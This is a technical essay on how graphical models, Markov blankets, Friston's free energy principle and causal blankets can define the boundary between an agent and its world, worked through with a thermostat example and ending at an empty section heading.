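# Agent boundaries and distance in graphical models of the world

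## The world as a network of random variables, and the question of where an agent ends

An agent boundary separates an agent, a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, from the rest of the world. Several researchers have tried to define such boundaries with graphical models. A graphical model is a network whose nodes are random variables. A missing link between two variables means that they are conditionally independent, so that once the values of some other variables are known, neither carries any further information about the other. If the network covers the whole world, the agent must be some part of it, and the problem is to say which part.

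The boundary of an agent is usually proposed to be a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it independent of those outside. The neuroscientist Karl Friston used Markov blankets to divide the world into internal, sensory, active and external states. A series of nested blankets also gives a rough notion of the distance between two parts of the world. Older theories of agents made little use of these ideas because they assumed the boundary from the start.

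### The boundary that standard theory assumes

Most formal models of an agent treat the agent and its environment as two separate systems. The agent receives sensory information and sends out motor commands, and nothing else crosses the boundary between them. This is called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. Yudkowsky points out in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* that nothing in such a world can kill the agent or change how it computes; the world can only send it data in a format that it reads. In the common formalisation, given in Arbital's *Cartesian agent*, the agent and environment are two Turing machines (idealised computers) that take each other's output as input. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), this separation is also the typical assumption in single-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning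 in which a system learns from rewards.

The purest case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with no limit on computation. At step $k$ it takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each $a$ is an action, each $o$ an observation and each $r$ a reward. $U$ is a universal computer, and every program $q$ is one hypothesis about the environment, with weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so that shorter programs count for more. AIXI picks the action with the highest weighted sum of future reward over all programs that fit the history, assuming that it will also choose well later. Each program takes actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. Nothing in the expression allows $q$ to change the maximisation itself, which is why *Formalizing Embeddedness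 Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist".

Real agents don't live like this. Yudkowsky's counterexamples are a psychedelic mushroom, which changes the agent's thinking as well as its input, and an anvil that the agent drops on its own head. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the contrast with two characters in *Embedded Agency*. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and never has to think about his own brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same pieces as her surroundings, is smaller than they are, and has no well-defined input and output channels.

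One resulting problem is division by zero. Suppose Emmy's model of the world includes Emmy and already implies that she will not take action $A$. Then $P(A) = 0$, and the probability of any result $B$ given that action, $P(B \mid A)$, is $0/0$. Another problem is deciding what a decision controls. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, a decision controls both or only one, depending on how you draw the boundary around "yourself".

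AIXI's hypotheses include only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. An environment that contains a second AIXI is not among them, so, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues, any guarantee that assumes the true environment is among the hypotheses no longer applies. The most direct fix would be to use a single probability distribution over the agent's actions and percepts, with the same rules for both. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* finds that useful guarantees about the actions are hard to obtain with this approach.

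### A bacterium that swims toward sugar

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, came to the problem partly through biology. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, he describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food. When a sugar cube is dropped into a tray of water, the concentration of sugar falls with distance from the cube. A single cell's measurements of this gradient are extremely noisy, so the cell has to track the concentration over time. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises. If the concentration falls, the cell stops, tumbles in place and sets off in a random direction. This brings a whole tray of bacteria to the sugar fairly quickly.

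In Wentworth's simplified account, the machinery starts with a molecule on the cell's surface. The molecule loses phosphate groups at a regular rate and gains them whenever it meets sugar, so the number of groups follows the sugar concentration outside the cell. An adaptation mechanism then returns the number to a baseline if the concentration stays high but stops rising. The resulting signal is high while the concentration is increasing and low while it is decreasing.

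Biologists describe a cell as gathering information, keeping a model of its surroundings and making decisions. But their equations are dynamical systems that describe only how chemical quantities change, with some feedback loops. Wentworth knows of no method for deriving a cell's goals or world model from these equations. Asking what the cell's model of the outside is also requires a boundary between inside and outside, and Wentworth argues that physics supplies no fundamental one.

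The obvious place to draw the boundary is the cell membrane, and that may be roughly right. But sugar crosses the membrane, the sensing molecule sits on it, and the chemistry obeys the same laws on both sides. Similarly, according to Arbital, the atoms inside a human are no different in type from the atoms outside. Wentworth still thinks the Cartesian boundary is a good way to think about agents, and he wants to know where it comes from.

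### A thermostat drawn as a graph

We can state the question exactly for a much smaller world with five binary variables: the outside temperature O, the room temperature R, a sensor S, a controller's memory C and a heater H. Time moves in steps. From one step to the next, O affects O and R, R affects R and S, H affects R, S affects C, and C affects C and H. This world contains a thermostat, and the question is which variables belong to it.

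The five-node diagram has a loop from room to sensor to memory to heater and back to the room. Bayesian networks, the kind of graphical model that matters most here, can't contain loops. Their arrows must form a directed acyclic graph, in which no path along the arrows returns to its start. Drawing one copy of every variable per time step removes the loop. The room at step 3 and the room at step 4 become different nodes, and every arrow points forward in time.

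*Learning the Structure of Dynamic Probabilistic Networks* (Friedman, Murphy and Russell, 2013) describes how to model a changing process as a network. It assumes that the next state depends on the past only through the present state, and that the rules of change stay the same at every step. The model then needs a small network for the starting state and another for a single transition, which can be copied, or "unrolled", for as many steps as needed.

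What the arrows buy is a short formula for the joint distribution, the table that assigns a probability to every combination of values. Call the nodes with arrows into $x_i$ its parents, $\mathrm{pa}(x_i)$. A Bayesian network over $n$ variables then factorises as

$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}(x_i)).$$

For one step of the thermostat world, with primes for the next step, the product is

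$$p(o' \mid o)\; p(r' \mid o, r, h)\; p(s' \mid r)\; p(c' \mid s, c)\; p(h' \mid c).$$

Over ten steps the world has 50 binary variables, and an unrestricted joint distribution over them needs $2^{50} - 1$ numbers, about $10^{15}$. The factorised version needs 18 for the transition (2 for O, 8 for R, 2 for S, 4 for C and 2 for H), and 5 more for the starting values if they are independent.

Two simplified variants keep the later arithmetic manageable. In both, there is no outside temperature, the heater has no effect on the room, and each sensor reading is wrong with probability 0.1. In the frozen room, R is a single fair random bit that never changes. In the fresh room, R is a new fair random bit at every step.

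| Variable at the next step | Full world: depends on | Frozen room | Fresh room |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, outside temperature | O | plays no part | plays no part |
| R, room temperature | O, R, H | keeps its value for ever | a new fair bit |
| S, sensor | R | copies R, wrong with probability 0.1 | copies R, wrong with probability 0.1 |
| C, controller memory | S, C | stores the last reading | stores the last reading |
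| H, heater | C | copies C | copies C |

Each entry takes its inputs from the previous step, so a reading reaches the memory one step after it appears at the sensor, and reaches the heater one step after that.

### Reading independences off the graph

The factorisation implies that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. The other independence relations in the graph follow from how three neighbouring nodes can connect.

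In the full thermostat world, $R_0 \to S_1 \to C_2$ is a chain. The room at step 0 and the memory at step 2 are dependent, but once we know the reading at step 1, learning the room at step 0 gives no further information about the memory. A fork behaves the same way. $R_0$ has arrows to both $S_1$ and $R_1$, which are dependent but become independent once we know $R_0$.

The collider reverses this. Both $O_0$ and $H_0$ have arrows into $R_1$. The weather and the heater at the start are independent, but they become dependent once we know that the room is warm at step 1. If it was freezing outside, for example, the heater was probably on.

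These cases combine into a rule called d-separation, which applies to graphs of any size. A path between two nodes is blocked if it contains a chain or fork whose middle node is known, or a collider where neither the middle node nor any of its descendants is known. If every path is blocked, the two nodes are independent given the known variables. This holds whatever numbers are in the tables, but an open path doesn't guarantee dependence. For example, the graph of the frozen room could include an arrow from heater to room, with a table that gives the same probabilities for the room whatever the heater does.

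### Markov blankets and Markov boundaries

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did much to develop Bayesian networks, coined the terms Markov blanket and Markov boundary in 1988. A Markov blanket of a variable is any set of other variables that, once known, makes it independent of everything else. A Markov boundary is a blanket that stops being one if any variable is removed. Some later papers blur this distinction. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, uses "blanket" for the minimal set, and *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, by Beck and Ramstead (2025), uses the two terms interchangeably. The distinction is worth keeping because a variable can have many blankets. Adding other variables to a blanket gives another blanket, and all the other variables in the world together always form one.

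In a Bayesian network, a node's parents, its children and its children's other parents form a blanket. The other parents are included because a shared child is a collider. Knowing the child opens a path to its other parents, and knowing them too closes it. For the memory at step 5, $C_5$, the parents are $S_4$ and $C_4$, the children are $C_6$ and $H_6$, and $S_5$ is the other parent of $C_6$. In a ten-step world, these five nodes separate $C_5$ from the other 44.

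Pearl was interested in Markov blankets because they simplify computation. Bruineberg and colleagues describe a network of 18 hidden and 2 observed variables in which one hidden node has a blanket of six variables. An approximate calculation for that node needs only those six, instead of an average over the 17 other hidden variables. Used this way, a blanket is a tool for calculation within a model, and Bruineberg and colleagues object to treating it as a physical boundary without further argument.

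The same recipe works for a set of nodes. Suppose the set is the whole history of C, the controller's memory at every step. Its parents outside the set are the sensor readings, its children are the heater states, and there are no other co-parents to add. The histories of S and H therefore form a blanket between the controller's memory and the room and weather. This fits how a thermostat works, since information comes in through the sensor and goes out through the heater. Beck and Ramstead explain that this works for whole histories because the blanket's path, once known, acts as a known driving force on two systems that are then independent of each other.

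They add that such independence generally fails for the long-run distribution of states at a single moment. A same-time blanket, which screens inside from outside using only its state at that moment, is a stronger requirement. In the frozen room, $S_t$, $C_t$ and $H_t$ are three separate noisy readings of one bit, so the memory still carries information about the room even when the current states of the sensor and heater are known.

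Even the blanket of histories doesn't show that the thermostat is an agent. The relation is symmetric, so the histories of S and H are as much a blanket for the room and the weather as for the memory. The weather also has a blanket, in the histories of R and H. Blankets can even divide times instead of things. The variables of one step on which the next step depends separate the past from the future. *A Stable Distance Persistence Homology for Dynamic Bayesian Network Clustering* (2026) calls these interface variables. In the full thermostat world, all five variables are needed, and in the frozen room R, S and C are enough. Beck and Ramstead, who favor the use of blankets, concede that finding one indicates only a possible division into two interacting subsystems. A theory of agents built on blankets therefore needs a further criterion for choosing among them.

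The boundary may not be unique either. In the frozen room, $C_6$ is an exact copy of $S_5$, so a minimal blanket around the room can include either one. This is awkward for a theory meant to determine whether the sensor or the memory is the edge of the thermostat.

All the blankets so far have been structural, meaning that they are fixed sets of nodes that cut the graph in two. A wider notion accepts any random variable that makes one part of the world independent of another, whether or not it is a node. Suppose the memory records ten readings in the frozen room. A structural blanket between the room and that record consists of ten sensor nodes. But seven warm readings and three cold ones give odds of $9^4$, or 6,561 to 1, that the room is warm, regardless of their order. Given the number of warm readings, the room is therefore independent of the memory's record, even though no node in the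 graph holds that number. The two notions differ most when the agent moves and no fixed set of nodes can follow it.

### Measuring dependence in bits

Independence is all or nothing, while real boundaries leak a little. Information theory supplies the measures. The KL divergence measures how far a distribution $p$ departs from a reference distribution $q$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

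The KL divergence of a bit that is 1 with probability 0.9 from a fair bit is $0.9 \log_2 1.8 + 0.1 \log_2 0.2 \approx 0.53$ bits. Swapping the two gives about 0.74 bits, so the divergence isn't symmetric and therefore isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

Mutual information is the KL divergence of the joint distribution of two variables from what it would be if they were independent:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

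Mutual information measures how many bits of information one variable provides about the other, and it is zero only when the two are independent. In the frozen room, a single reading and the room share about 0.53 bits. This matches the earlier figure because a reading changes the probabilities of the room's two possible states from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1.

Once readings have had time to arrive, the memory in the frozen room also carries 0.53 bits about the room's present state. The memory in the fresh room carries 0.53 bits about the room's state two steps earlier, when the reading was taken, but none about its present state, because the room has been redrawn since. The sensor, memory and heater work the same way in both variants, so how much the inside of a system reflects its present surroundings also depends on the surroundings themselves.

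Conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, is the same quantity given a third variable:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = \sum_{x,y,z} p(x,y,z) \log_2 \frac{p(x,y \mid z)}{p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid z)}.$$

In the frozen room, a second reading gives someone who already has the first about 0.21 more bits about R. Conditioning can also create information. Two independent fair coin flips have no mutual information, but given whether they match, each determines the other, and the conditional mutual information is one bit. The conditional mutual information $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$, so a blanket is a $Z$ that makes it zero between inside and outside. When it isn't zero, its size measures how much the blanket leaks.

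The data processing inequality concerns chains. If $X \to Y \to Z$, so that $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$. The proof takes one line. The information that $Y$ and $Z$ jointly carry about $X$ can be split in two ways,

$$I(X;Z) + I(X;Y \mid Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z \mid Y),$$

and the last term is zero because of the chain, while the second can't be negative. In the frozen room the memory copies a reading without error, so all 0.53 bits survive. If the memory also flipped one bit in ten, 0.32 would survive, and after another such copy into the heater, 0.20.

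The limit applies to everything that passes through the middle of the chain, taken together. A controller with enough memory to count its readings could carry more than 0.53 bits about the frozen room, because two readings jointly carry 0.74 bits and the total approaches one full bit as readings accumulate. But no controller, however it works inside, can carry more information about the room than the combined histories of its sensor and heater do.

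## Friston's partition into internal, sensory, active and external states

Karl Friston's free energy principle describes anything that persists, from a cell to a brain, as if it were drawing inferences about its surroundings. This requires a boundary between the thing and its surroundings, which Friston defines using Pearl's Markov blanket. Pearl defined blankets as sets of nodes in a model, and Friston applies the idea to physical quantities that change over time. He divides each blanket into a part for sensing and a part for acting.

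### Four kinds of state

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, sorts the variables of a system into external, sensory, active and internal states. The sensory and active states together form the blanket, and nothing passes between inside and outside except through it. Two one-way rules tell sensing from acting: internal states do not directly affect sensory states, and external states do not directly affect active states. Writing $\eta$ for external, $s$ for sensory, $a$ for active and $\mu$ for internal states, the equations of motion are

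$$\dot\eta = f_\eta(\eta, s, a) + \omega_\eta, \qquad \dot s = f_s(\eta, s, a) + \omega_s,$$
$$\dot a = f_a(s, a, \mu) + \omega_a, \qquad \dot\mu = f_\mu(s, a, \mu) + \omega_\mu.$$

A dot marks a rate of change, each $f$ is the average motion, and each $\omega$ is random noise. The equations constrain the system by leaving $\mu$ out of the first two functions and $\eta$ out of the last two. The thermostat fits this pattern, with the controller's memory as its only internal state.

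| Kind of state | What may directly affect it | In the thermostat | In Friston's picture of a cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | external, sensory, active | O and R | the surroundings |
| Sensory | external, sensory, active | S | the membrane |
| Active | sensory, active, internal | H | filaments of the cytoskeleton |
| Internal | sensory, active, internal | C | the interior |

These rules concern influence over time. The principle also needs a same-time blanket, which is a condition on probabilities at a single moment:

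$$p(\eta_t, \mu_t \mid s_t, a_t) = p(\eta_t \mid s_t, a_t)\; p(\mu_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

In 2013 Friston argued that if forces have a short range, distant parts of a system cannot affect each other, so they must be conditionally independent.

The condition has a very simple form when all the variables are jointly Gaussian. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, state it with the precision matrix, the inverse of the matrix of covariances. A blanket exists exactly when the entries linking internal to external variables are zero. Their example has one external, one blanket and one internal variable, in that order:

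$$\Pi = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Pi^{-1} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 4 & -2 \\ 1 & -2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero in the corner of $\Pi$ means that inside and outside are uncorrelated once we know the blanket variable $b$. They are still correlated overall, because the corresponding entry of the covariance matrix isn't zero. The correlation is 1/3, which gives about 0.085 bits of mutual information.

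The example also shows what "inference" means here. Given $b$, the expected external and internal states are both $-b/2$, so the average internal state for a given $b$ determines the average external state. Da Costa and colleagues call this correspondence a synchronisation map. It exists whenever any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. With one variable of each kind, it is enough that the internal variable depends on the blanket at all, given the rest. This condition is so weak that a stone whose core warms with its surface might meet it.

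Friston's own claim in 2013 was stronger. Suppose that the internal states encode a probability distribution $q(\eta \mid \mu)$ over the external ones, a "belief" in the statistical sense. The free energy is then

$$F(s, a, \mu) = -\log_2 p(s, a, \mu) + D\big(q(\eta \mid \mu)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid s, a, \mu)\big).$$

The first term measures how improbable the system's state is. The second is the KL divergence of the encoded belief from the correct one. According to Friston's free energy lemma, internal and active states move, on average, in directions that decrease $F$, and the second term is zero, so the belief is correct.

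### The primordial soup

To illustrate the argument, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 subsystems, each something like a large molecule. Every subsystem has a position, a velocity and three electrochemical quantities that follow the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos. Subsystems affect the chemistry of others within one unit. They repel each other strongly at very close range and attract each other weakly when their chemistry is synchronized. Friction slows them, and they fall toward a common centre. Friston prevented a randomly chosen third of the subsystems from influencing the chemistry of the others. The main run lasted 2,048 simulated seconds.

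He then looked for a blanket in the adjacency matrix $A$, which records every pair of subsystems that came close enough to interact during the last 256 seconds. From it he built

$$B = A + A^{\mathsf T} + A^{\mathsf T}A.$$

We can mark any set of subsystems with a vector $\chi$ of ones and zeros. When we multiply $\chi$ by $B$, the first term of $B$ picks out the set's children, the second its parents and the third its children's parents. The subsystems outside the set with non-zero entries in $B\chi$ form its blanket. For example, if we mark C in the thermostat, the blanket is S and H.

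The formula needs a starting set. To choose it, Friston used the principal eigenvector of $B$, which scores each subsystem by how strongly it belongs to the most interconnected cluster, and labelled the eight subsystems with the highest scores internal. He labelled blanket members sensory if external subsystems affect them and active otherwise. The blanket had 38 members, and the other 82 subsystems were external.

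The eight internal subsystems lay close together with the blanket around them, and the active subsystems supported the sensory ones much as a cytoskeleton supports a membrane. The subsystems that could not influence others had drifted to the edge. Friston then tested whether the chemistry of the internal subsystems predicted the movement of the external ones. As a control, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time. Five of the 82 external subsystems scored higher than the best score in the control, and the one predicted best was the farthest from the internal cluster. Friston gives the probability of this by chance as 0.00052, but that is the binomial probability of six or more, and the probability of five or more is about 0.003. Both figures treat the 82 subsystems as independent, although they interact.

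In a last set of runs he stopped the active, the sensory or the internal subsystems from influencing their neighbours' chemistry. Each time the structure broke up within 512 seconds, while the untouched soup kept its shape. Friston concluded that life is an "inevitable and emergent property" of any ergodic random system with a Markov blanket. (In an ergodic system, the share of time spent in a state settles down to a fixed probability.)

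The runs show a cluster that its own interactions hold together and that carries traces of distant events. They are weaker evidence about blankets, because the formula defines a blanket from the graph and would have returned one for any eight subsystems. It does not test whether the probabilities made the internal subsystems independent of the external ones, given the states of the 38 in between.

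### Why missing arrows are not enough

The frozen room shows how the step from influence to probability can fail. No arrow joins R and C, but S, C and H hold three separate readings of the room, each wrong with probability 0.1.

Suppose we know S and H. They agree with probability 0.82, in which case the room is as they indicate with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988. Otherwise they disagree and the odds are even. The average uncertainty left about the room is $0.82 \times 0.095 + 0.18 \times 1 \approx 0.258$ bits. Now add C. The three readings are unanimous with probability 0.73, which makes the room's state almost certain, and they split two to one with probability 0.27, which leaves the majority right with probability 0.9. The remaining uncertainty is $0.73 \times 0.015 + 0.27 \times 0.469 \approx 0.138$ bits. The room started with one full bit of uncertainty, so

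$$I(R;C \mid S,H) = I(R;S,C,H) - I(R;S,H) = 0.862 - 0.742 = 0.120 \text{ bits}.$$

About four fifths of this comes from the cases where S and H disagree and the memory breaks the tie. The figure would hardly change if the room changed state once in a thousand steps on average instead of staying frozen for ever. That would make the system ergodic, so a defender of the free energy principle couldn't object that it isn't.

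Nor does the problem depend on discrete steps. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, prove that neither the rules of influence nor the same-time condition implies the other. One of their counterexamples is a noisy linear system with one variable of each kind. Every variable decays at rate 1, and every influence that Friston's rules permit between two different variables has strength $-2/3$:

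$$\dot\eta = -\eta - \tfrac{2}{3}(s + a) + \omega_\eta, \qquad \dot s = -s - \tfrac{2}{3}(\eta + a) + \omega_s,$$
$$\dot a = -a - \tfrac{2}{3}(s + \mu) + \omega_a, \qquad \dot\mu = -\mu - \tfrac{2}{3}(s + a) + \omega_\mu.$$

As the rules require, $\mu$ is missing from the first two equations and $\eta$ from the last two. But the steady state's precision matrix has $-12/85$ in the corner entry linking $\mu$ and $\eta$, which must be zero for a blanket. The resulting dependence between internal and external states, given the sensory and active states, is small, at about 0.017 bits. In a second example, the internal and external variables affect each other directly, with a coefficient of about $-0.08$, yet the corner entry is exactly zero because the different routes of influence cancel. So obeying the rules about which variables directly affect which is neither necessary nor sufficient for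 a same-time blanket.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, grant the point and give a formula that explains it. At a steady state the average motion has two parts. One part climbs toward more probable states, and the other circulates among states of equal probability. Let $J$ be the matrix of direct influences and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $-\ln p$, which in the Gaussian case is the precision matrix. Then

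$$J = (Q - \Gamma)H,$$

where $\Gamma$ describes the noise and $Q$ the circulation. If nothing circulates and the noise is equal everywhere, $J$ is just a multiple of $H$, and a missing influence is the same thing as a conditional independence. But $H$ is symmetric, so every influence would then run equally in both directions, and the one-way rules could hold only where there is no influence at all. One-way influence needs circulation. With circulation, each entry of $J$ mixes several entries of $H$, and a zero in one no longer guarantees a zero in the other.

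To fix this, they rule out circulation between the external and sensory states on one side and the active and internal states on the other, while allowing it within each group. Together with some extra zeros in $H$, this makes both conditions hold. They add that the principle was only ever meant for systems where both hold, and concede that early versions did not make this explicit. They also warn in a footnote to the reply that the rule of parents, children and children's parents, which was used to find the soup's blanket, does not carry over directly to the influences in a dynamical system.

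Biehl and colleagues also dispute the free energy lemma. In their simplest counterexample, both blanket conditions hold, the active variable influences the external one, and the internal variable is connected to nothing. The correct belief about the external variable changes with the active variable, but the internal variable doesn't, so no belief encoded in it alone could stay correct. They note that later versions attach the belief to the most likely internal state given the blanket, which is a different proposal that their proof doesn't address. They also leave open whether the general idea can be made to work.

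### Blankets over whole paths

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) make another critique in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* According to Sakthivadivel's summary in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), they argue that the principle's usual form, which uses probabilities over states, is uninformative about the dynamics of many physical systems. Sakthivadivel accepts that their derivations are largely correct and that the usual form doesn't suit certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version using probabilities over whole paths would restore the principle's explanatory power.

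A path here is the full history of a variable over some period. In the frozen room, C at any moment is a copy of S one step earlier, so someone who knows the sensor's whole history learns nothing more from the memory. The 0.12 bits fall to zero. The same happens in any system that follows Friston's rules in discrete steps, provided that the noise on the two sides is independent. With primes for the next step, the probability of one transition is a product,

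$$p(\eta', s' \mid \eta, s, a)\; p(a', \mu' \mid s, a, \mu).$$

When the paths of $s$ and $a$ are fixed, the first factor varies only with the external path and the second only with the internal path. The same is true of their products over all the steps. The internal and external paths are therefore independent given the blanket's path, as long as the internal and external states were independent given the blanket at the start.

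Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, define an agent's boundary this way. They first state the result for an undivided blanket $b$, whose motion may depend on both sides at once, and then split it into sensory and active paths. The undivided version is too permissive, because it again allows a collider. Suppose that $b$ changes at a rate equal to the sum of an external and an internal variable, plus noise. Its path is then a noisy record of that sum, so anyone who knows this path and one of the variables can estimate the other. Besides distinguishing senses from actions, the one-way rules prevent this, because under them no blanket variable responds directly to both sides.

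A blanket defined over paths is much larger, because it includes every past and future state of the sensors and actuators. No agent has access to all of these states when it acts. A thermostat, for example, can use only the past sensor readings it has stored. A path blanket is good evidence that all influence between two regions passes through a given channel, but it gives little support to the idea that internal states reflect the outside world through the blanket's present state.

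### Weak blankets, and too many of them

One could also accept a blanket that lets some influence through. *The Markov blanket trick*, by Raja and colleagues (2021), argued that any system the free energy principle describes must have a blanket and that some interesting systems have none. A comment on it, *One person's modus ponens* (2022), accepts the logic but denies that those systems lack blankets. It points to work on "soft blankets" of this kind and on a "blanket index" that is zero when the blanket is perfect. In that work, the probability of finding such a blanket between subsets of a system approaches one as the number of dimensions grows.

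That addresses the objection that blankets are rare, but if nearly any division of a large system has an approximate blanket, having one does little to distinguish an agent from an arbitrary region of the world.

Friston never expected a unique boundary, and wrote in 2013 that a system can have many blankets. An animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of cells, which enclose those of nuclei. He thought a candle flame cannot have a blanket, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of interactions among its molecules almost at once. To distinguish living things, he conjectured that their blankets have unusually low entropy, meaning that the blankets' states vary little. He recognized that a petrified stone also has low entropy, so he further suggested that organisms move around among their states while returning to a limited number of them.

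*A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (2019) made the regress part of the definition. The states of a thing are mixtures of the blanket states of smaller things, which in turn contain smaller things. From far away, a planet is a point with a position and a brightness. At finer scales it has weather, then cities, then people, each with a brain behind its own blanket. No scale is privileged except the one that matters for the thing in question. This removes the need for a single correct boundary, but identifying which part of a network is the agent still requires a reason to prefer one scale.

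### In the model or in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues name two ideas that the literature had conflated. A "Pearl blanket" is a tool for calculation within a model, and a "Friston blanket" is meant to be a real boundary of the system being modeled. They argue that getting from the first to the second takes further technical and philosophical assumptions.

This worry applies to the thermostat, where the blanket depends on how detailed the model is. Suppose we add a variable W for the wire that carries readings from the sensor to the controller. The blanket around the memory's history then consists of the histories of W and H instead of S and H, although the thermostat itself hasn't changed. Merging the sensor and the controller into one variable would move the blanket again.

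Some defenders read blankets as physical boundaries. *Multiscale integration* calls a Markov blanket an "existential boundary" and identifies the cell's blanket with its outer membrane. But Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023), in *On Bayesian mechanics*, deny that the principle is a metaphysical claim about what things really are. They say it starts from a stipulated definition of a thing and provides a way to write down theories of whatever meets that definition. On that reading the objection is much weaker, because the principle describes how a system behaves once someone has divided it from its surroundings, and the choice of where to divide it has to be made on other grounds.

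### Causal blankets

The data processing inequality also implies that, with a same-time blanket, internal states can carry no more information about the present outside world than the present blanket does. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, point out that this rules out ordinary memories, because a person may remember something about the world that no current sensation reflects and no current action expresses.

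Their alternative asks what each side contributes to the other's next step. Start with two processes, $X$ for the agent and $Y$ for the environment, and write $X_{\le t}$ for everything that has happened in $X$ up to time $t$. A summary $U_t$ of the agent's past is sufficient if

$$Y_{t+1} \perp X_{\le t} \mid (U_t,\, Y_{\le t}),$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". Given the environment's own past, then, $U_t$ holds everything in the agent's past that helps to predict what the environment does next. The smallest such summary puts two of the agent's histories in the same class whenever they lead to the same predictions for every possible past of the environment. Rosas and colleagues call this the active part, $A$. The sensory part, $S$, is the smallest summary of the environment's past that predicts the agent's next step. Together they form the causal blanket.

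In the full thermostat world, let the agent be the memory and heater, and the environment be the weather, room and sensor. The room's next temperature depends on the agent only through the current heater state H, and the memory's next state depends on the environment only through the current sensor reading S. The causal blanket is therefore the current S and H. In the frozen room, where the heater does nothing, the blanket is just S. The memory can still hold 0.12 bits of information about the room beyond what S and H provide, because the definition only restricts how one side's past affects the other side's future.

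Rosas and colleagues prove that every pair of processes has a causal blanket, which is unique up to relabelling. The processes don't need to be in a steady state, and their next step may depend on more than the present one. Because every pair has a causal blanket, having one can't show that either process is an agent. Someone also has to choose the pair beforehand. The method works only in discrete time, and when some variables are unobserved, the blanket captures predictive rather than causal relations.

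It can also miss dependence altogether. Suppose that at every step $X$ and $Y$ both take the value of the same new coin flip. Neither past helps to predict the other's future, so the causal blanket is empty, yet the two share one bit at every step. Rosas and colleagues measure what escapes in this way with

$$I(X_{t+1}; Y_{t+1} \mid X_{\le t}, Y_{\le t}).$$

When this quantity is zero, the whole paths of $X$ and $Y$ are independent given the causal blanket, which is then also a blanket in Pearl's sense. When it is large, they suggest that the system may not divide well into an agent and an environment. The quantity can help compare different ways of dividing the system.

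### A blanket around a flock

If Markov blankets can nest, a group of agents might have its own. In *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025) simulated 100 "birds" on a ten-by-ten grid, each heading in one of four directions. Each bird observes the headings of its eight neighbours and chooses its own by minimising free energy, which tends to align it with them. Over several steps, the birds form large groups that share a heading.

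Maisto and colleagues report that a blanket forms around such a flock during the first six steps. To find it, they linked each pair of birds that shared a heading at least once in that period, and weighted the link by how often the pair did so. They then computed the graph's Fiedler vector, which gives each bird a number so that strongly linked birds get similar values. Birds with high values are inside the flock, and birds with low values are outside. Birds with values near zero form the blanket, and are classed as active or sensory depending on which side they have more links with.

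This finds the border between two clusters. The cut-off for "near zero" usually covers the lowest 10 to 20 percent of absolute values, so about 10 to 20 birds end up in the blanket however the flock behaves. The procedure never tests whether the birds inside are independent of those outside, given the birds in the blanket. A link means that two birds flew the same way, which can happen at opposite corners of the grid without either affecting the other. In the soup, by contrast, links joined subsystems that could interact.

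The study's other measurements don't depend on the blanket. In 500 runs, a predator appeared at a random place at step 5, before a large flock had formed, and again at step 35. Birds that sensed it fled in random directions and alarmed their neighbours. Alignment collapsed sooner after the second appearance, although alarm spread by the same rule both times. Maisto and colleagues suggest that information may travel more efficiently through a flock. A simpler possible explanation is that the birds were still lining up at step 5, which by itself would delay any visible fall in alignment.

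In 1,000 runs they also measured how much pairs of birds revealed about which quarter of the grid the predator was in. Pairs revealed more than expected by chance, although single birds did not. Information available only from the pair is called synergistic. For example, two coins together determine whether they match, but neither coin alone gives any clue. Averaged over all 4,950 pairs, the synergy exceeded chance only for the second predator. It did so for adjacent birds with both predators, for birds three or five squares apart only with the second, and for birds seven squares apart with neither. This is evidence of information spread across birds at a distance from one another. However, the pairs came from the whole grid, regardless of whether the birds were inside the flock, in its blanket or outside it, so the result doesn't tie this shared information to the boundary.

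## Critch's directed blanket and the measurement of leaks

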